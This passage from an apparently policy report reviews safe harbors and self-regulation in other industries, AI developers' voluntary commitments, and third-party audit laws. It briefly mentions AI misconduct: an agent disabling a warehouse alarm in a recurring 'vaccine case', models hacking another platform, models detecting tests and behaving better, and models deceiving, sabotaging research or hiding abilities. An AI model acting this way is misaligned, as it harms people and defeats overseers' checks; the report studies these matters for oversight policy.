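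Federal health privacy rules now contain a similar exemption. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, a health care organization that loses properly encrypted data does not have to report a breach. The federal exemption is narrower than the blanket state ones because it does not apply if someone has also obtained the encryption key. But it still rewards only one of the many precautions that protect patients' data.

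Later cybersecurity laws reward companies for having a whole security program. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company an affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach if its written program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its program. Utah and Iowa have since created similar defenses. Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, and Texas limits this protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee restricted class actions over data breaches in 2024 without requiring companies to follow any standard, so its law also protects careless companies.

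A 2021 federal amendment applies a weaker version of the idea to fines. Regulators who penalize or audit a health care organization must consider whether it had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months, but they do not have to reduce the fine.

The effect of these laws on security is harder to isolate than the effect of the encryption exemption. Companies with better security detect more breaches, so the number of detected breaches can rise even as security improves. Comparing Ohio companies with those in neighboring states wouldn't work well either, because a company based elsewhere can use the defense if someone sues it in an Ohio court. Even if clearly more companies followed the frameworks, that wouldn't show that security had improved, since the hospitals also met the terms of their exemption.

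### Medical guidelines

Doctors have long sought protection from malpractice suits when they follow published treatment guidelines. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed closed claims from 2002 to 2009 in Oregon and asked how each would have ended under this protection.

The rule would have helped very few doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that it would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in 1 percent of claims. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, gives a lower figure, 3 out of 970, and adds that another 14 cases would probably have gone against doctors because they had not followed the guidelines. On KevinMD's numbers, doctors would have lost more cases than they gained.

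The reviewers also found 41 cases in which following the guidelines would have spared the patient harm. The rule could have prevented harm in all 41 only if every doctor had complied. The study takes the doctors' behavior in past cases as given, so it cannot show whether the offer of protection would have changed it. Protection that applies to 1 percent of claims seems unlikely to change many doctors' habits.

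The number is likely small partly because guidelines do not cover most of the situations that lead to lawsuits, just as the standard in the vaccine case did not cover alarms. Another likely reason is that doctors who follow good guidelines usually win anyway. California's plaintiffs' lawyers said the same about developers when they opposed SB 813.

In the 1990s, Maine tried letting participating doctors in four specialties use compliance with state guidelines as a defense in malpractice suits, but they hardly ever invoked it. A review commissioned by MedPAC (2010), which advises Congress on Medicare, still listed guideline safe harbors among the "less tested" malpractice reforms.

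### The chemical industry's safety program

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt and that offered a better reputation as the reward. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.

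King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used emissions data from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

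That second result became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This test was weak, because most members joined at the start and few companies changed status afterward. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the program.

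The program looked worse on pollution when studied over a longer period. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used factors that predicted membership but should not have affected pollution directly, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

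The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they simply matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger figure rests on the questionable assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by pushing companies to join. A manager under that pressure might improve safety across the whole plant even if the company didn't join. The smaller estimate seems safer to rely on, and it would still be a worthwhile improvement.

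Who is harmed may explain the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Companies may have used the program's advice where it also protected their own assets and ignored it elsewhere.

Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry. That harm shrank after Responsible Care began. The program thus seems to have protected the industry's reputation, so members got at least part of their reward even though they polluted no less than other companies.

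Critics blamed the lack of outside checks. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programs tend to have outside pressure and an impartial way of judging compliance. In 2005 the association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors.

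This change offers an unusually good test because existing members had to accept audits whether they wanted them or not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

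Accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit. The second study's result is harder to dismiss because plants report their emissions every year. The audits may have failed because they checked management procedures instead of pollution. The companies also paid the auditors, and researchers tested an alternative to this arrangement in an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India.

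### Certificates for good management

ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's environmental standard, resembles the audited version of Responsible Care. An outside auditor certifies that a company has a system for managing its effects on the environment, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. Customers may prefer certified suppliers, and the certificate can improve a company's standing with regulators.

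Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported better results for this standard. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with environmental law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, from the same year, they found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They accounted for each facility's past record and adjusted statistically for the choice to join. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the possibility that companies sought certification when they were already planning to clean up.

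*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, even though the standard is not about worker safety, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. The large gap in survival also suggests that the adopters may have been better run in ways the matching missed.

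These studies bear directly on AI because ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, works the same way. They show that certified companies often perform better. The Responsible Care studies are more relevant to a government considering making audits a condition of a reward, because they tested what happened when a program imposed audits on companies that had not asked for them.

### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

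The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, runs the Voluntary Protection Programs. A workplace with a strong safety system and a low injury rate can get public recognition and an exemption from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects the workplace after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

Before a workplace can join the program, a team of about three to five people typically visits for four days, interviews workers and checks the injury records. Some of the team may be volunteers from workplaces already in the program. Workplaces at the top level, called Star, then get another visit every three to five years.

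In *Voluntary Protection Programs*, its evaluation for 2024, OSHA reports that the 1,006 members at fixed sites outside construction had injury rates 53 percent below the averages for their industries. OSHA calculates that they avoided 3,605 injuries. But members need a low injury rate to join, so they would have injury rates well below average even if OSHA did nothing for them after admitting them.

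The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized OSHA in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) for never comparing members with similar workplaces outside the program. OSHA had paid Gallup to evaluate the program, but only 34 percent of members completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. In 35 percent of the cases GAO could check, the injury rate a member reported differed from the rate OSHA found on site. One workplace reported a rate of zero when the real figure was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers.

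GAO also looked at what happened after workers died. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 people died at 30 member workplaces. Five workplaces withdrew and OSHA put another five on conditional status. It let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal incidents. It also let a workplace keep its Star rating after citing it for seven serious violations related to a death. (OSHA had not finished investigating the other three.)

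OSHA had reasons to be lenient. It gave its regional offices targets for signing up new members, so officials would not want to lose existing ones. Membership grew from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. In 2008 the agency also made the injury-rate requirement easier to meet.

The problems lasted for years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 13 percent of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or citations for safety violations. OSHA's policy let workplaces with above-average injury rates stay in the program for up to six years, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. Another audit by the same office, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017), examined deaths among contractors' employees, whom a member's own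 injury figures may not include. In June 2026, OSHA added honors to the program for workplaces that have held Star status for at least 15 or 25 years, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026).

None of this proves that the program fails. Some employees told GAO that joining had led to fixes for hazards they had complained about for years. But giving up inspections can lead to more injuries. In California, workplaces that the state chose at random for inspection went on to have about 9 percent fewer injuries than similar workplaces it had not chosen. The program could still make sense if inspectors used the time they saved to visit workplaces that are more dangerous.

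### Liability limits for terrorism and nuclear accidents

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their security products failed to stop a terrorist attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product, such as a bomb scanner or a stadium's security plan, and decides whether it works. Approval caps the seller's liability for an attack at an amount of insurance that the department sets. A higher level of approval gives the seller a defense that fails only if the seller deceived the department in its application. This is close to immunity, but the seller must first produce evidence that the product works.

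The reward has hardly mattered in court because it applies only to attacks that the department declares to be terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM Resorts argued that the act protected it because the concert's security company had the higher approval. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle the victims' claims, so no court ruled on the argument. Attacks on protected sites are too rare to reveal whether the act has made Americans safer, and counting approved products would show only that companies want the protection.

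The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for nuclear accidents to the combined insurance of the reactor operators, now about $16 billion. It was meant to get companies to build reactors at all. Every licensed operator gets the limit, so it does not reward careful operators over careless ones. In the worked example, an unconditional limit on damages made the large developer stop taking care.

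Reactor operators have reasons to be careful that the developer in the example lacked. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, but cleaning up the ruined reactor cost nearly $1 billion. A federal regulator can also close a dangerous plant. Because these risks also encourage care, nobody can tell from the industry's record how the limit affected safety.

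After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect members' plants. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care, citing research in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". However, every American operator belonged to the institute, so there was no comparison group, and the regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years.

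### Do outside checks, penalties or measured results explain the differences?

| Scheme | Outside check | Penalty for falling short | Measured result required | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket encryption exemption | None in advance | Must notify customers if the data was not encrypted | No | More publicized breaches |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Expulsion possible but not used | No | Fewer accidents, no benefit for pollution |
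| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Loss of membership possible | No | No detectable change |
| ISO 14001 | Yes | Loss of certificate | No | Better compliance, lower emissions |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Yes, by government | Removal possible but often not used | Yes, injury rates | Unknown |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes, by industry experts | Regulator can close the plant | Partly | Probably good, but no comparison group |

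Outside checks alone do not explain which programs succeeded. ISO 14001 has them and did well, but Responsible Care showed no detectable change after adding them. The workplace program kept members with serious violations even though it has government inspectors on site.

Whether a program required a result does not explain the pattern either. The workplace program has the clearest numerical target in the table, but employees told GAO that managers used the target to press workers not to report injuries. If a reward depends on a figure the company supplies, the company can improve the figure without improving safety.

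Penalties seem a more promising explanation, provided that somebody uses them. The nuclear institute could pass a bad report to a regulator that might close the plant, while the chemical association and OSHA rarely or never removed anyone. Factories that reported their own violations under the EPA's Audit Policy also followed through more often when regulators watched them closely. The main evidence against this explanation is ISO 14001, which did well even though its penalties are weak, as Potoski and Prakash acknowledge in their title. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only six schemes and they differ in several ways.

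How much a company itself loses from a failure may matter as much as any of these features. Responsible Care did better on accidents, which hurt the company, than on pollution, which mostly hurts others. The owner of a nuclear plant can lose the whole reactor in an accident. A scheme may work best when it helps companies avoid their own losses, which is also when they least need a reward.

### How AI differs

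AI developers often do not bear those losses. When the agent in the vaccine case switched off the alarm, the developer's computers and model were unharmed. Apart from lawsuits and penalties, the main harm to the developer is to its reputation. This makes AI safety more like pollution than like plant explosions, and the chemical program did worst on pollution. A safe harbor that removed the lawsuits would make AI safety even more like pollution.

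Because there are few frontier developers, they can watch each other more easily, as nuclear operators do. But nuclear operators faced little competition and did not lose customers by making their reactors safer. AI developers compete fiercely, so each has more to gain from skimping on safety, and antitrust law limits how far they can punish one another for it.

Having so few companies also makes any scheme hard to evaluate. The chemical researchers had thousands of plants to compare. If ten AI developers joined a scheme that halved each one's annual chance of a major accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, they would have a 60 percent chance of avoiding any major accident over five years, compared with 36 percent without the scheme. Five years without a major accident would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme worked, and a single accident would not show that it had failed.

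AI also changes much faster than the industries these schemes were built for. OSHA re-evaluates its best workplaces every three to five years, and approvals under the SAFETY Act typically last at least five. The leading AI model in December 2023 was GPT-4, and an approval granted then would provide almost no information about the agents that developers sell in December 2026. Even the one year that Ohio gives companies to adapt to a new framework is longer than some models stay in wide use.

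Major accidents are too rare to measure safety by, so a scheme for AI would have to reward low rates of some more frequent event, such as an agent disabling an alarm in a simulation. The workplace program shows the risk of relying on developers' own reports. If outsiders ran the simulations and kept changing them, developers would have less opportunity to hide bad results or prepare for a particular test.

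## Do AI developers keep safety promises they made voluntarily?

AI developers keep some of their voluntary safety promises, but outsiders can confirm only about half. Sixteen companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 the average company had published evidence of keeping 53 percent of its commitments. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises and gained mainly a better reputation by keeping them. The record therefore gives a rough idea of how developers behave when the reward for safety is weak.

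### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. According to *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

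Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published. They initially agreed on 76 percent of the scores, though two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

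OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple had the lowest, 13 percent. The results also varied enormously from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
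| Share safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

Keeping the only promise in the table that every company kept was also good marketing. Of the eight broad commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with half at zero.

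A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have done something. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret, so the 17 percent may be low partly because they disclosed little. The low score on rewards for reporting flaws is stronger evidence against the companies, because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them. A company that has not announced a reward probably doesn't offer much of one.

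Some scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI had published the results of outside testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed, so its credit for outside testing may reflect existing practice. The first seven signatories had an average score of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74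 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other signatories. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped, but its members are also some of the richest developers. The study did not score companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed, so it cannot separate the effect of signing from existing differences between companies.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

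At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of companies, including many of the same ones, promised to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how each company will identify severe risks and what it will do about them. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and a few joined later, but only twelve had published a framework by December 2025.

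*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded those twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. At least one company had already promised each of those practices, so the others cannot easily claim that the practices are impossible.

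These scores measure what the companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. They do not mean that the typical company broke 82 percent of its Seoul promises, because the Seoul commitments required much less than the 65 criteria. The researchers worked at the nonprofit SaferAI and took their criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that thinks those industries are a poor model for AI could reasonably dispute its score.

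The weakest areas would matter under any model, though. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Several companies judge their risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their frameworks.

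Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. This looks like a breach of the Seoul agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which allowed companies to change their approach but in which they promised to explain their reasons publicly.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

California's SB 53 made some of these promises legally binding in January 2026 by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The first prominent accusation came a month later, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

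OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that this was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on proxy tests and its staff's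 judgment.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before a model's release depended on it. The ambiguity may also protect the company. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), even a professional reviewer who grades a company directly against its commitments may have to rely heavily on interpretation.

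Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises can therefore backfire by encouraging them to promise less. If a developer promises only to "consider" pausing training when a test shows a certain result, rather than to pause, it can hardly break that promise. Most of the twelve frameworks already use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions. Rewarding companies for following their frameworks would have the same problem unless the law also set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

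In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the previous year, Fortune (2026) reported. The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice?

The EU's Code differs from the White House and Seoul promises because it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the other signatories are small European companies, which gave up little by signing because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. The leading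 Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which had no legal effect, but refused the Code, which has legal consequences. This suggests that voluntary commitments attract many signatories partly because companies risk little by signing.

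The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after enforcement began, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with the Code's three chapters another way. If so, Meta may have gained little by refusing to sign.

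Other developers that signed have still had safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many had happened and what the companies had changed. Meta, which did not sign, has also disclosed an incident, so the incidents alone give no reason to think that signatories are safer or more dangerous. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups complained that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and called for the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations.

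### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

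The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The article links part of the accord, on stopping models from hacking other systems, to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed. The chemical industry likewise started its safety program after the Bhopal disaster. Companies probably benefit most from a better reputation when they have just damaged theirs.

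The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These promises fill gaps, since internal audits were among the weakest parts of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. They are also more specific than the 2023 commitments, with a December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor. But a company could meet that deadline just by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will set the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors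 will report to the companies' boards. Unless the companies publish the results, outsiders will know that audits happened but not what they found.

Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores averaged 71 percent. Based on that record, they will probably do most of what they promised by the deadlines, especially the publicly visible parts.

### Is early government access really voluntary?

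Reputation may not be the only reason to cooperate, because the administration has shown it can take a model off the market. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. But on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from public use until July 1.

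Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", and OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system. It says that OpenAI agreed to the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that every other developer now faces the same implicit threat. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

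The administration disputes this. A White House official said that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Before the export controls, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let a Commerce Department center evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Just Security explains that the government could not lawfully require a license without authority from Congress. But officials can still threaten to use export controls, because those already have a legal basis.

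The critics argue persuasively that developers now have a strong reason to agree to the government's requests. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual sales, a delay of 12 days, the time between GPT-5.6's limited launch and its reported approval, would hold up about $160 million. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Quick permission to release a model could therefore be one of the most valuable rewards a government can offer.

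The administration's framework is currently a poor reward for safety because the public does not know how a developer earns its benefits. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Trump in September asking him to release it, and in November the administration was still refusing. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. If the conditions are secret, a developer may gain more by keeping good relations with officials than by making its models safer, and outsiders cannot tell whether a favored company got easier terms.

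## How could anyone check that a developer has earned the reward?

To reward careful developers, a government needs someone who can tell them apart from careless ones and has no reason to hide the difference. Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and California will soon designate and register auditors. But these laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. In the best experiment on that arrangement, at factories in India, auditors passed most of the plants that exceeded the limit on soot and dust.

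An AI model's behavior is also harder to measure than a chimney's smoke, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### What would the auditor measure against?

Under Illinois's SB 315, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following that framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the developer sets the thresholds, so, as with California's SB 53, it can comply more easily if its promises are vague.

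Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will identify standards with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. Those engineers know well how models fail, but they work for the companies that will be judged against the standards. Each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so developers could choose the IVO with the easiest ones.

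The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. The law requires an audit only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell whether the other 373 had broken the law or had no tool that it covered.

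Under a safe harbor, companies would want a narrow audit to count as proof that the whole company is safe, rather than arguing that the audit rule does not apply to them.

### How much would the auditor need to see?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

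| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's responses to tests, and some documents about that model | Gaps between documents and practice, and models the company did not mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and testing logs, incident records, and staff across the company | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
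| 3, high | Years | Any system, record or decision, including the models' inner workings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In the vaccine case, a level 1 auditor could put the agent in a simulated warehouse and see whether it disabled an alarm. But suppose the developer had already seen the agent do this and left it out of the documents it gave the auditor. A level 1 auditor who didn't think of testing alarms would never find out. A level 2 auditor might come across the failure in the developer's testing logs or hear about it from an engineer. A level 3 auditor could search every log.

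The higher levels also cover more than a company's safest product. A developer may have a carefully controlled public chatbot and a much riskier version that only its own staff use. Even an accurate audit of the chatbot could give a false impression of the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already do level 1 and that level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They hoped levels 3 and 4 would be feasible in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Many of them work for organizations that test, audit or insure AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but they openly state what each level would miss.

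These costs are small compared with the rewards. In the worked example, immunity saved the large developer $70 million and the small one $20 million, so even the small developer would willingly pay $1 million for a level 2 audit. A legislature that offers protection worth tens of millions of dollars can reasonably demand more than a few weeks of testing.

### What the new laws require

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
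|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | State designation of expert auditors as IVOs | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who gets the audit report? | The public (redacted) and two state offices | Not stated | The audited company |
| Penalty | Fines on the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The IVO can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration |
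| Date | Audits begin in January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registry due by January 2029 |

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation, and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary. The Illinois law is the strongest of the three because it requires an audit and makes some of the result public.

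Illinois's fines are weak, however. In the worked example, faking compliance was $35 million cheaper than complying, so a $3 million fine would not deter a developer from faking it even if the auditor caught it every time. Illinois depends on lawsuits and bad publicity for the rest of the deterrence.

The IVOs that California designates under SB 813 must report each year on their methods, their funding and any changes to their applications, but they do not have to report how any developer performed. The state can suspend an IVO for reasons that include misleading the state, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. But the law does not require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests to check its findings.

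From January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI law. To register, auditors must supply their procedures, any certifications they hold and a description of up to 500 words, but they don't have to pass an examination, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the act's. The act's most useful requirement may be that auditors list anything important they could not see, but the list goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it.

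The deadlines are poorly coordinated. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria for good auditors are due, and a year before the registry has to open. Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

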